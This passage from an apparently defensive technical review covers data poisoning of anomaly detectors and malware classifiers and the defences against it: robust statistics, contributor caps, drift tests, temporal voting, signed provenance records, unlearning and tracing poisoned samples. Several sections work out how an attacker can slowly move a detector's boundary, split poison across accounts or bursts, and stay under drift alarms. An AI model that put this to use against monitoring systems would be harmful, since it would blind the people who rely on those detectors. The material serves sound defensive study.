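| Growing by 5% a week, for three weeks | 50% |

The gradual attack was twice as successful as the strongest one-week attack in the table, although traffic never grew by more than 5% a week. Three 5% increases compound to about 16%, which an engineer might notice when comparing the last week with the first. A 2009 follow-up, *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, found that gradual attacks needed much less extra traffic than quick ones and took only moderately longer. Describing normal traffic with more than four patterns did not protect the detector.

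The same group then built a sturdier detector, ANTIDOTE, and tested it against three kinds of poisoning (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009, *Antidote*). ANTIDOTE still looks for the main patterns in the traffic but measures variation by the median absolute deviation, which a few extreme values barely affect. Suppose nine readings on a link run from 96 to 104 in steps of one. Their standard deviation is 2.6, and their median absolute deviation, the median distance from the middle reading, is 2. If an attacker raises the highest reading from 104 to 150, the standard deviation increases to 16, but the median absolute deviation is still 2.

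Poisoning changed ANTIDOTE's model much less than it changed ordinary PCA's, and ANTIDOTE kept a better balance between missed attacks and false alarms. But its protection depends on most readings being unpoisoned, because an attacker who adds a little traffic in most five-minute intervals can also shift a median.

### What it costs to move the centre

The Abilene experiments show that gradual poisoning works, but they do not show how its cost grows with the size of the shift. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked this out for a simpler detector. It represents each network request as a point in space, computes the centre *c* of *n* stored points, and raises an alarm if a new point lies more than a fixed radius *r* from the centre. If a new point *x* raises no alarm, the detector updates the centre:

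*c*<sub>new</sub> = *c* + (*x* − *c*) / *n*

The centre moves 1/*n* of the way towards each accepted point. An attacker makes the fastest progress by placing every point at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the malicious request he eventually wants to send. Each point then moves the centre by *r*/*n*, which is a thousandth of the radius when there are 1,000 stored points.

Let *D* be the total distance the centre has moved in the attacker's direction, measured in radii. A malicious request half a radius outside the boundary will pass once *D* reaches 0.5. In the update rule above, *n* stays constant, as it does when a detector learns from a sliding window of recent data. If the attacker supplies all the new points, *i* of them move the centre by

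*D* = *i*/*n*, so he needs *i* = *nD* points.

A detector with unlimited memory never discards anything, so its *k*th new point has a weight of only about 1/(*n* + *k*). The steps become smaller as the memory grows:

*D* ≤ Σ<sub>*k*=1…*i*</sub> 1/(*n* + *k*) ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*), so he needs at least *i* = *n*(e<sup>*D*</sup> − 1) points.

The table compares the two costs for *n* = 1,000.

| Distance to move the centre, in radii | Points needed, unlimited memory | Points needed, sliding window |
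|---|---|---|
| 0.058 | 60 | 58 |
| 0.179 | 196 | 179 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 5 | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

With unlimited memory, an attacker needs about 30 times as many poisoned points to shift the detector by five radii. But unlimited memory also stops the detector from adapting to legitimate changes in the data, because after a million points each new one has a weight of a millionth.

The first two distances in the table come from real traffic. Kloft and Laskov recorded web requests at a German research institute for ten days and took 20 exploits from a security testing toolkit. Exploits are inputs that take advantage of a software flaw. With the radius set so that 0.1% of honest requests raised an alarm, the nearest exploit lay 0.058 radii outside the boundary and the furthest 0.179. At such short distances, unlimited memory would have made the attacker send at most 17 extra requests,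 so it would have offered almost no protection.

Which old point the detector discards also makes little difference. Kloft and Laskov expected attacks to be harder if the detector discarded the stored point most similar to the new one, since this should keep the data varied. In simulations the centre still moved at a steady rate, and with many features it moved faster than under the basic rule. With a window of 250 real requests, all 20 exploits passed after the attacker had sent roughly 5 to 88 requests (2% to 35% of the window size).

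### A cap that patience cannot beat

These costs assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. Suppose instead that each new point comes from the attacker with probability *ν* and from an honest user otherwise. If the centre has moved by *D*, the attacker's next point lies at *D* + 1 in his chosen direction. Honest points lie at 0 on average, because they are still spread around the original centre. The expected position of the centre after one more point is therefore

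E(*D*<sub>new</sub>) = *D* + (1/*n*) × [*ν*(*D* + 1) + (1 − *ν*) × 0 − *D*] = *D* + (1/*n*) × [*ν* − (1 − *ν*)*D*]

The attacker's push, *ν*, is constant, while the pull of the honest points, (1 − *ν*)*D*, grows as the centre moves away from them. The centre stops moving, on average, when the two are equal:

*D*<sub>max</sub> = *ν* / (1 − *ν*)

This agrees with Kloft and Laskov's theorem, which also gives the expected shift after *i* points from all sources:

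E(*D<sub>i</sub>*) = [1 − (1 − (1 − *ν*)/*n*)<sup>*i*</sup>] × *ν* / (1 − *ν*)

The part in square brackets rises from 0 towards 1, so the shift approaches the limit without passing it. For an attacker with 5% of the data, the limit is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053 radii. With a window of 1,000 points, the expected shift is 0.032 radii after 1,000 requests, of which the attacker sent about 50. It is 0.052 after 5,000 requests and still below 0.053 after a million. The nearest exploit needs a shift of 0.058, so the expected shift is never large enough for it to be accepted. Without a cap, 58 requests would have been enough.

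The formula also gives the share of the data an attacker needs to control for a particular target, *ν* = *D*/(1 + *D*). This is 5.5% for the nearest exploit and 15.2% for the furthest. In simulations with real requests, the attack on the nearest exploit failed when the attacker controlled 4.5% of the data and succeeded at 6%. The attack on the furthest failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

*Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010), an earlier version of the analysis, concludes that an attack below the critical share fails even with unlimited effort. However, the limit applies only to the average shift, and the centre also fluctuates by chance. With 1,000 stored points and a 5% share, the theorem allows a long-run standard deviation of up to 0.024 radii, so a very patient attacker might find a moment when the nearest exploit passes. With 100,000 stored points,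 the standard deviation is at most 0.0024, and such moments become rare. A larger window therefore makes the limit more dependable but slows the detector's adaptation.

### What breaks the bound

The limit rises quickly with the attacker's share:

| Attacker's share of the data | Limit on the shift, in radii |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |

The share that matters is the total one attacker supplies, under any name. If an operator allows each source 1% of the data, an attacker with 20 accounts can supply 20% and move the centre by up to 0.25 radii, more than any of the 20 exploits needs. Fake accounts weaken Gmail's contributor caps in the same way.

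The cap also has to hold at all times, not just on average over a day. The institute's server received about 14,500 requests a day, so 5% of a day's traffic is 725 requests. An attacker who sent them all during an hour with no honest traffic could move the centre of a 1,000-point window by 0.725 radii. The operator could prevent this by applying the cap to each window and either discarding the surplus or waiting for more honest data.

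Drift is harder to control. The derivation assumes that honest data stays centred on the same point. If its average moves by *δ* radii in the attacker's direction, the same calculation gives a limit of

*D*<sub>max</sub> = *δ* + *ν* / (1 − *ν*)

With a 5% share and a drift of 0.02 radii, the limit is about 0.073, and two of the 20 exploits become possible. Waiting becomes useful again, because an attacker who has reached the limit can hold the centre there until legitimate traffic drifts in the direction the attacker needs.

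The derivation further assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. As the centre moves, some honest points on the far side fall outside the radius and raise false alarms. If the detector leaves them out of training, the honest pull weakens and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest monitoring the false-positive rate, and stopping the updates and returning to a safe version when it exceeds a limit *α*. If honest data is spread symmetrically along the attacker's direction, the expected shift is then at most

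(*ν* + *α*(1 − *ν*)) / ((1 − *ν*)(1 − *α*))

They found that a limit of 0.5% was workable for the web traffic, since a much lower one would have kept updates switched off most of the time. If the attacker's share is 5%, the maximum is then 0.0579 radii, just below the 0.058 that the nearest exploit needs. A 1% limit raises the maximum to 0.063, so the exploit could pass.

Measuring the false-positive rate takes time and requires traffic that the operator knows is harmless. Kloft and Laskov propose holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, until the operator has a reliable estimate. Harmless changes in traffic can also push the rate over the limit. Updates then stop when the detector most needs them, and an attacker might trigger this to keep the detector out of date.

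### Neural detectors in a water treatment plant

Industrial detectors often monitor physical measurements that should follow from others, as the water level in a tank follows from the flow into it. This could make these detectors harder to poison than one that measures only distance from a centre. Kravchik and Shabtai's *Can't Boil This Frog* (February 2020) reached that conclusion after testing autoencoders, neural networks that compress sensor readings into fewer numbers and then try to reconstruct them. A large difference between the readings and the reconstruction raises an alarm.

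The experiment used data from SWaT, a small working water treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. The simulated attacker knew everything about the detector and could falsify one sensor, for example by reporting a low water level so that the plant kept filling a tank until it overflowed. The attacker moved the false readings gradually towards the value needed for the attack, and the detector retrained only on readings that raised no alarm.

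None of the ten recorded attacks could get past the detector at full size. Four passed after Kravchik and Shabtai made the false readings more moderate. The detector missed the moderated version of one of these even without poisoning, and halving the alarm threshold stopped it. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three. Kravchik and Shabtai conclude that such detectors "cannot easily be manipulated".

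Later the same year, in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021), the two researchers and a colleague simulated seven attacks on the plant's water-level sensors. All seven succeeded when the detector examined very short sequences of readings. In the first study, two of these attacks had failed even at the smallest size tested once the model included four related sensors. With the same four sensors, they now needed only one or two poisoned samples. The extra sensors therefore gave less protection than they had appeared to in the first study.

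The two studies used different false readings, which may explain much of the contrast. In the first, one recorded attack reached 1.814 on a scale where normal readings ran from 0 to 1. In the second, the researchers altered normal recordings by no more than the width of the normal range. Neural detectors may therefore resist extreme values but still learn to accept false readings that look plausible. Neither paper tests this explanation separately.

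The second study also shows that, on artificial signals, an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept almost any false reading, limited only by the range of values the network could produce. The experiments had no cap on poisoned data, and many used several times as much of it as original training data. Kravchik and colleagues doubt that an attacker could continue for so long in a real plant, because normal drift would undo the poisoning and an operator might notice.

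They tested three defences:

| Defence | Effect on poisoning | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower alarm threshold | Needed more poison, and many attacks failed | More false alarms if set too low |
| Sequences of 30 readings | Six of seven attacks still worked, mostly with more poison | F1 score fell from 0.846 to 0.828 |
| Two detectors with different sequence lengths | Needed 62 poisoned samples, compared with 5 or 8 for one detector | Two models to run; tested only on artificial signals |

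Lowering the threshold seems to have the fewest drawbacks of the three defences, since on the plant's data it could go from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. For one attack, the researchers found that poisoning stopped working entirely below a certain threshold. Longer sequences or a second detector mainly made the attacker supply more data, which gives little protection against someone with time and no limit on how much data they can supply.

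*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) reports a later test on a simulated chemical plant, which showed that plants under active control are difficult to poison. A false reading goes to the plant's controller as well as to the detector. The controller may respond by opening a valve or starting a pump, which changes readings the attacker does not control. Tests on fixed recordings leave out this reaction, so they may make poisoning look easier than it is.

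### When the poison arrives all at once

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, compared 11 detectors on the same water plant in August 2026. They added recordings of attacks to the supposedly normal training data, as could happen if someone tampered with a plant's archive or mislabelled part of it. The added recordings amounted to 1% to 10% of the clean data. The table shows some of the results for recordings chosen at random.

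| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1 with clean data | F1 after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences | Reconstruction of 30 readings | 0.881 | 0.440 with 1% |
| Local outlier factor | Density of similar readings | 0.876 | 0.398 with 1% |
| Angle-based detector | Angles to similar readings | 0.874 | 0.305 with 1% |
| Autoencoder for single readings | Reconstruction of one reading | 0.867 | 0.566 with 10% |
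| Nearest neighbours | Distance to similar readings | 0.848 | 0.335 with 1% |

The scores of four other detectors hardly changed. PCA lost at most 0.045 from a clean F1 score of 0.813, and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data, lost at most 0.068 from 0.814. Isolation Forest and a histogram-based detector lost almost nothing, but they started lower, at 0.733 and 0.771. An operator who chose a detector by clean score alone would have picked a fragile one.

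Detectors that compare a reading with its neighbours are fragile because one injected recording can make every similar attack look normal. Ozbek and colleagues' experiment probably exaggerates this weakness. They split the readings at random for every detector except the sequence detector, so a test reading could come from the same attack as an injected one, only seconds later. A real attacker would benefit as much only by injecting readings very close to those of the later attack.

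PCA was stable here but not in the Abilene experiments, and the slides of *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* also describe it as extremely sensitive. The results probably differ because Rubinstein and colleagues chose extra traffic that would change PCA's main patterns, while Ozbek and colleagues inserted existing attack recordings without adapting them to the detector.

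They also set each detector's alarm threshold using clean, labelled data, which an operator with a poisoned archive might not have. Most importantly, they trained each detector only once, so the results do not show how far PCA or the other stable detectors would move if a patient adversary adapted the poison to each new version over many rounds of retraining.

### Comparing with a fixed reference

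Slow poisoning can get past a release test like Kaspersky's, which compares each model only with its predecessor. Suppose an operator retrains every week and investigates if the centre has moved by more than 0.02 radii since the previous version. An attacker who moves it by 0.01 radii a week never triggers an investigation, and after six weeks the detector accepts the nearest exploit.

One remedy is to compare each version with a fixed reference, an old model that the operator has checked carefully. Another is a cumulative-sum test, a standard method in industrial quality control, which adds up small changes in the same direction:

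*S<sub>t</sub>* = max(0, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *d<sub>t</sub>* − *k*)

Here *d<sub>t</sub>* is the shift in week *t*, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary change. The test raises an alarm when the sum *S<sub>t</sub>* exceeds a limit *h*. Shifts smaller than *k* reduce the sum, so random movements back and forth tend to cancel out, while steady shifts larger than *k* add up.

The table shows when each test would raise an alarm if the centre moved by the same amount every week. The limits are 0.02 radii from the previous version and 0.03 from the fixed reference. For the cumulative sum, *k* is 0.005 and *h* is 0.02.

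| Shift per week, in radii | Previous version | Fixed reference | Cumulative sum | Nearest exploit passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | Never | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
| 0.008 | Never | Week 4 | Week 7 | Week 8 |
| 0.005 | Never | Week 7 | Never | Week 12 |

Both remedies catch the faster attacks in time, but the slowest attack stays within the cumulative sum's allowance. A smaller allowance would expose it but also cause more false alarms.

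The tests measure how much the data has shifted, not what caused it, so the alarms would come in the same weeks if the whole shift were benign drift. Such drift can be large. Kravchik and colleagues cite a study in which the water plant changed so much between two recordings that a detector trained on the first was useless on the second. In a plant like that, a test against a fixed reference would eventually raise an alarm even without an attacker, and somebody would have to find out why the readings had changed.

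An operator can reduce these alarms by replacing the reference periodically, but each replacement also erases the record of earlier poisoning. If the operator replaces it every six weeks, an attacker can move the centre by 0.004 radii a week, or 0.024 before each replacement, and never reach the limit of 0.03. After 15 weeks, the detector accepts the nearest exploit. The operator therefore needs to check each new reference against data that the attacker could not have influenced. Limits based on collection dates can help to find such data.

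A reliable cap makes the alarms easier to interpret. If an attacker can supply at most 5% of each window and the window is large, poisoning alone cannot move the centre by much more than 0.053 radii. A shift of 0.1 radii would mean that either honest traffic has drifted or the cap has failed, and the operator can check both.

The operator must also choose what to measure, since a detector with thousands of features can move in thousands of directions. One option is to keep a collection of known attacks and record how far each lies outside the detector's boundary after every retraining. If the nearest attack's margin falls from 0.058 to 0.050 and then to 0.042, the detector is moving towards accepting it, whether the cause is poisoning or drift. This check takes little computation. It gives a warning before an attack passes, but only for attacks similar to those in the collection.

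## Using collection dates and signed records to limit and undo an attack

Someone who starts poisoning a feed in March cannot add samples to the data the operator collected in January. If the collection dates are reliable, the operator knows which models an attack of a given length could have influenced, however many samples the attacker sent. After an alarm, records of these dates also help the operator find the poisoned samples, retrain without them and choose an earlier model to run in the meantime.

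### Measuring an attack in months

Because an attacker can get around a limit on samples by opening more accounts, Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, measure an attack by time. Earliness is how long ago the attack began, and duration is how long it lasted:

earliness = *t*<sub>end</sub> − *t*<sub>first</sub> + 1

duration = *t*<sub>last</sub> − *t*<sub>first</sub> + 1

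Here *t*<sub>first</sub> and *t*<sub>last</sub> are the months of the first and last poisoned samples, and *t*<sub>end</sub> is the last month of training data. If the data runs through December and the attacker supplied samples in October and November, the earliness is three months and the duration is two.

Both measures depend on the assumption that the attacker can choose when to submit a sample but cannot give it a date outside the period of the attack.

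### Letting monthly models vote

Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, trains a separate model on each month's data, and the latest *k* models vote on every new file. Each month the operator trains one new model and retires the oldest, so training takes about as much compute as ordinary monthly retraining. Running *k* models on every file takes more compute than running one, although the models can share feature extraction.

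An attack with an earliness of *τ* months can influence only the *τ* newest models. In the worst case, all of them vote for the wrong label. The winning label *y* is therefore safe if, for every other label *y*′,

*V*(*y*) ≥ *V*(*y*′) + *τ* + *b*

where *V* counts the votes of the models older than the attack, and *b* is 1 if a tie would go to *y*′ and 0 if it would go to *y*.

Suppose twelve monthly models vote on a malicious file, the operator treats a tie as benign, and an attack began three months ago. Of the nine models older than the attack, seven vote "malicious" and two vote "benign". Even if the attacker controls all three of the newest models, "benign" gets only five votes. The condition holds, since 7 ≥ 2 + 3 + 1, and the file stays blocked.

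Now suppose the attack began five months ago, and two of the seven "malicious" votes came from models that it could have influenced. The seven oldest models then voted five to two for "malicious". "Benign" could get 2 + 5 = 7 votes, so the guarantee no longer holds. The attack might still fail, because it needs at least four of the five newest models to vote "benign", but the operator has no proof that they won't.

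With twelve models and two labels, a malicious verdict is safe from an attack only if at least seven models that predate the attack vote for it. If the attack began six months ago, only six models predate it, so even a unanimous verdict is not guaranteed to be safe.

A limit on how long an attack lasted allows a similar guarantee, even if the operator doesn't know when it happened. A three-month attack could have influenced any three consecutive models. A ten-to-two malicious vote is still safe, because at least seven of the malicious votes came from models the attack didn't reach. Training each model on several months of data weakens this protection. If each model used three months, the same attack could influence five models, and only a unanimous vote would be safe.

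The operator can also apply the condition to past verdicts, even if the data may already be poisoned. If all twelve models call a file malicious, only an attack that began at least six months ago could have produced that verdict. If the vote is seven to five and the newest model is among the seven, one month of poisoning might have been enough to produce it.

The voting used in temporal aggregation would make Kaspersky's trigger dated a year ahead harder to plant. Poison sent in a single month would influence only one vote, so the attacker would have to keep sending it for about half the months in the vote. A patient attacker may be willing to do that, and an attack that never pauses eventually reaches every model. Even so, the attacker has to stay active for longer, which gives other audits more samples to examine. Contributor caps are still needed to limit the attacker's share in every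 month.

### A test on news headlines

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published over 71 months, from February 2012 to December 2017. The models had to assign each headline to one of 41 categories, such as politics or travel. From the 37th month on, the researchers used each month's headlines to test models trained only on earlier months, for a total of 91,329 test headlines.

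A single model trained on the latest month had an accuracy of 54.09%. Using the vote of 24 monthly models instead lowered accuracy only slightly. For a sizable share of the headlines, the verdict was guaranteed to stay correct under attacks that began as much as 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted as long as 6 to 9 months. The 8 to 11 months is close to the maximum, because even a unanimous vote of 24 models can withstand attacks that began at most 11 or 12 months earlier, depending on how ties are broken.

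The researchers calculated these guarantees from the votes of models trained on clean headlines, without staging an attack. The guarantees therefore cover any kind of poisoning within the time limits, including clean-label poisoning and backdoors. However, they depend on HuffPost's publication dates, which an outside contributor could not have forged. Malware feeds don't necessarily have dates that reliable.

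### Why the protection delays learning

The guarantee means that nothing collected in the last few months can change certain verdicts, not even correct labels for new malware. If a new malware family resembles harmless software and all twelve older models classify it as benign, the vote protects this wrong verdict as strongly as it would a correct one.

If the older models never recognise the new family and each new monthly model does, the vote takes seven months to flag it, because seven of the twelve models must recognise it. With 24 models it takes 13 months. Twelve weekly models would shorten the delay to seven weeks, but they could guarantee a verdict only against attacks that began up to five weeks ago. Changing the interval between models lengthens or shortens both figures together.

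Old data affects some categories more than others, as the headlines show. The next table gives the accuracy of a single model trained on the latest one, six or twelve months of data.

| Category | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All headlines | 54.1% | 53.5% | 53.2% |
| World news | 59.0% | 36.8% | 25.6% |
| Politics | 62.1% | 55.4% | 54.0% |
| Travel | 52.3% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
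| College | 42.3% | 51.7% | 57.3% |

Overall accuracy fell by less than one point, while accuracy on world news fell by 33 points. Accuracy on travel and college improved because the benefit of the extra examples outweighed the harm from their age. A malware detector could similarly improve on old, rare families and get worse on those that change quickly. An operator who tests temporal aggregation should therefore measure recall by family and by the date each family first appeared.

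One compromise would be to block a file if either the newest model or the vote classifies it as malicious. The newest model could catch new families immediately, and the older models would still catch known malware that the newest one misses because of recent poisoning. But this rule would not stop attacks that cause false alarms, such as the one on Kaspersky's quarantine model, because a poisoned newest model could block a legitimate company's mail on its own. It would also add the vote's ordinary false alarms to those of the newest model. Wang and Feizi did not test such a rule.

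### What a training-data record must contain

Temporal aggregation needs reliable dates, and removing an attacker's data needs more than dates. For every sample, the operator should be able to look up at least the following:

| Entry | Use |
|---|---|
| First-seen time, set by the collector | Assigns the sample to a training period |
| Source | Finds everything else the same supplier sent |
| File hash | Shows whether the file has changed and finds exact copies |
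| Processing steps | Lets an auditor recompute the features and find a faulty step |
| Dataset version | Shows exactly what a model learned from |
| Models trained on that version | Shows which models to withdraw |

The collector has to set the first-seen time because attackers can forge many other dates. A malware author can change the build date inside a Windows program, and a spammer can write any date in an email's header, but neither can make the first-seen time earlier than the file's arrival at the company's server. The first-seen time doesn't show when someone wrote the program, but the guarantee doesn't depend on that.

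Labels need dates as well. Suppose a file arrives in January and an attacker gets its label changed in June. If the operator retrains the January model with the new label, the attack affects a model built five months before the attack began. The operator can prevent this by leaving old models unchanged and treating the relabelled file as June data. The drawback is that temporal aggregation then keeps using some models trained on wrong labels until those models are retired, even though honest analysts have since corrected the labels.

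The model entry should also name any earlier model that helped to produce the new one. Some companies start each training run from the previous model's parameters, or use its verdicts as labels. Poisoned samples can then influence later versions even when they are no longer in the training set. A search for models trained directly on those samples would miss these versions.

### What hashes, signatures and logs prove

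A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash, so a match shows that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded its hash. A match doesn't show who made the file or whether it is harmful. Comparing hashes also doesn't find close variants, because two nearly identical programs have unrelated hashes.

A digital signature links the hash to a signer, who signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the data and that nobody has altered them since. An intruder who steals the private key can also produce valid signatures.

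An append-only log protects the history of the data. In a common design, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

*h<sub>i</sub>* = *H*(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *e<sub>i</sub>*)

where *e<sub>i</sub>* is the new entry and *H* is the hash function. If someone changes entry 40 in a log of 100, every hash from the 40th onwards changes. An intruder who controls the log could recalculate all of them, so someone outside the operator's system should keep a copy of a recent hash. The log then exposes anyone who adds poison to January's data in June, which would otherwise break the assumption about dates. It cannot help if the collector's clock was wrong or the intruder already controlled the collector in January.

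None of these methods shows that the data were trustworthy when they arrived. The harmless Android apps that Lan and colleagues got labelled as malicious could all have had valid hashes, signatures and log entries, and so could every false "not spam" report at Gmail. C2PA, a group that develops standards for recording the origin of media, notes in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that a dataset's signed hash can verify that no poisoning attack has modified it. This is true only of changes made after signing, and a dataset that was already poisoned when it was signed would still pass the check.

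### Official guidance and signing standards

*AI Data Security* (May 2025), joint guidance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in three other countries, applies these methods to training data. It recommends signing the original data and having each person who changes it sign the revision. An altered sample should become a new entry with a description of the change. The operator should check the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the operator should stop the run and audit the whole database.

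Hashes can stop one attack that the guidance describes. Some public datasets contain only links to files on other websites. When a website's registration expires, an attacker can buy the address and replace the files. Buying enough addresses to poison a dataset can cost as little as $60. If the dataset's publisher recorded a hash for each original file, anyone who downloads a replacement can detect the change and discard the file.

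The agencies also recommend a defence that uses time much as Wang and Feizi do. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can make false edits just before a page is copied, and the copy will include them before editors notice. The agencies recommend randomising the order in which pages are copied, or freezing edits long enough for review. More generally, they favour any reasonable measure that requires an attacker to control the data for longer.

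The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published advice on AI supply chains in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. According to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026), agencies from seven other countries co-signed the update, which recommends quarantining and testing AI data before fully adopting it. Quarantining a malware feed could filter out brief reversals in antivirus votes, but it would delay the use of every new sample and would not expose a wrong label that nobody later corrects. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* leaves each organisation to decide which of the measures to prioritise.

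Standards for signing finished models are further along than standards for recording how they were made. Google (2025) announced a stable version of a model-signing library in April. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described a common format for such signatures. The signer lists the hash of every file in a package, including the model's parameters, its settings and any datasets, and signs the list. The recipient can check that the package came from the expected publisher and that no listed file has changed.

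A list that contains both a model and a dataset does not prove that the publisher trained the model on that dataset. Maruseac and colleagues planned to add training-data sources to the format later. Sharif describes the same gap in a draft for an internet standard. Signatures made with Sigstore, a widely used signing system, cover model files but not where the training data came from. Two common formats for listing a model's components record the model's origins, but without cryptographic proof. An operator who wants to know which models were trained on a poisoned sample therefore still has to keep its own record of the data used to train each model.

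### Removing a source after an alarm

Suppose a company retrains its classifier every week, and in week 16 an analyst finds that one supplier has been sending poisoned files. The first step is to stop accepting that supplier's data. According to the records, its first file arrived in week 10, so the company should suspect every version from week 10 onwards. If the week 9 version did not depend on the supplier in any other way, the company can return to it at once, but that version will miss some malware that has appeared since.

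Meanwhile, the company retrains the week-16 model without the supplier's data, runs both versions on the same files and has analysts check some of the files on which they disagree. Chance and the smaller training set will cause some disagreements, so the company should also train a few models after removing the same number of samples at random. If removing the supplier's data changes many more verdicts than removing random samples does, that data had an unusual influence. A company that uses temporal aggregation can instead drop the affected monthly models from the vote, although fewer models give a weaker guarantee.

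Removing the whole source wastes its honest samples, but deleting only the samples that analysts have identified as poison can leave much of the damage in place. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, planted backdoors in image classifiers by poisoning 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the photographs, and assumed that the operator had found anywhere from a single poisoned photograph to all of them. Retraining from scratch without the identified photographs repaired only 40.7% of the damage on average, because the remaining poisoned photographs planted the backdoor again. In a training set of 50,000 photographs with 2% poison, an operator who finds 80% of the poison still trains on 200 poisoned photographs.

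Schoepf and colleagues did better with machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of certain data without full retraining. Their method finds parameters in the poisoned model that matter much more for the known poison than for the rest of the data, and reduces them. It repaired 93.7% of the damage and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average. An earlier version repaired 83.4% and lowered it by 5.7 points.

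Unlearning is less dependable than those averages suggest. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on flipped labels and backdoors, assuming the operator had identified the poison. Their success depended heavily on the attack and its settings. One method kept the model accurate when it removed 2,500 flipped labels but not when it removed 5,000. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that attackers can choose data that make some unlearning methods much slower. When the records identify a whole suspect source, retraining without its data is the safer permanent repair. Unlearning may help when the operator has found some of the poison but cannot tell who supplied the rest.

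### Tracing an attack to its training samples

Sometimes the operator has no suspect source, only a malicious file that the model wrongly passed. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes the first system for tracing such an error in a neural network back to the poisoned samples. The system starts by dividing the full training set into two groups according to how each sample affects the model's parameters. It then approximately removes one group's influence from the model and tests the model on the misclassified file again.

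If the model is at least as confident in the wrong verdict as before, the group it forgot was not responsible. The system sets that group aside, divides the remaining samples again and repeats the process until it can exclude no more. The test condition is

*L*(without the group) ≤ *L*(original model)

where *L* is the model's loss on the wrong verdict, so a low loss means high confidence. In one experiment on photographs, the original loss was 0.09. It was 0.02 after the model forgot an innocent group and 6.91 after it forgot the poison.

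Shan and colleagues also traced the clean-label backdoor that Severi and colleagues had planted in a Windows malware detector. The tracing system found 98.2% of the poisoned samples, and 99.2% of the samples it flagged were poisoned. The search took about 58 minutes on 600,000 training samples. Spectral signatures, adapted for the same task, found only 15.1% of the poisoned samples, and 97.9% of the samples flagged were not poisoned. The tracing system did much better partly because it worked from an actual attack, which a screen used before training does not have.

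The same process can show that an error did not come from poisoning. Malware can also evade an unpoisoned model, and in those cases forgetting either group should weaken the wrong verdict. Shan and colleagues tested four attacks of this kind, along with ordinary mistakes, and the system never attributed the error to poisoned data. But they warn that an attacker might craft an error that makes an innocent supplier look responsible. The system identifies samples, so the operator still needs reliable provenance to connect them to a supplier, and a person should confirm the finding before anyone acts on it.

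### When several suppliers share the poison

Later work showed that tracing by removal can fail when two suppliers send the same poison. If the operator removes only one supplier's data, the other's keeps the backdoor in place, so the wrong verdict doesn't change and each supplier looks innocent. The retraining comparison after an alarm can fail for the same reason, so the operator should also try removing the data of several suspicious suppliers at once.

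Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, avoid removing data at all. They save copies of the model during training and compare the samples' gradients, meaning their effects on its parameters. The score of a training sample *z* for a misclassified file *a* is

*I*(*z*, *a*) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *η<sub>t</sub>* × cos(*g<sub>t</sub>*(*z*), *g<sub>t</sub>*(*a*))

where *g<sub>t</sub>* is the gradient at saved copy *t*, *η<sub>t</sub>* is the size of the training steps at that point, and the cosine is high when both gradients point in a similar direction. A supplier's score is the average of its highest-scoring samples, so a large number of harmless files cannot hide a few poisoned ones. A second supplier with the same poison does not lower the score either.

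In a test against Severi and colleagues' malware backdoor, UTrace identified 98.4% of the malicious suppliers, compared with 5.9% for a method that unlearns one supplier's data at a time. The next table shows results on photographs from ten suppliers, with thresholds meant to flag about one in a thousand innocent suppliers.

| Attack | Malicious suppliers | Found by forgetting | Found by UTrace |
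|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with wrong labels | 1 | 100% | 99.8% |
| | 4 | 100% | 95.5% |
| Attack on one group of samples | 1 | 92.1% | 72.2% |
| | 4 | 1.6% | 24.0% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 1 | 79.4% | 35.3% |
| | 4 | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| Clean-label attack on one photograph | 1 | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| | 4 | 0% | 0% |

Forgetting still worked well against the simple backdoor, even with four malicious suppliers. But when a single supplier added random labels to the poisoned photographs, Forgetting identified the supplier in only 22% of cases, compared with 99% for UTrace. Neither method could reliably trace the clean-label attacks when four suppliers each contributed part of the poison. Rose and colleagues suggest that tracing these attacks may require several misclassified files instead of one. The malware result therefore doesn't show that UTrace would find every clean-label attack on a detector.

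*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a tracing method for federated learning. Such methods usually depend on information saved during training. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) points out that they don't work for code-completion models whose gradients nobody has kept. Gradient methods don't apply directly to decision trees either, so operators of tree-based detectors have to rely more on source records and retraining.

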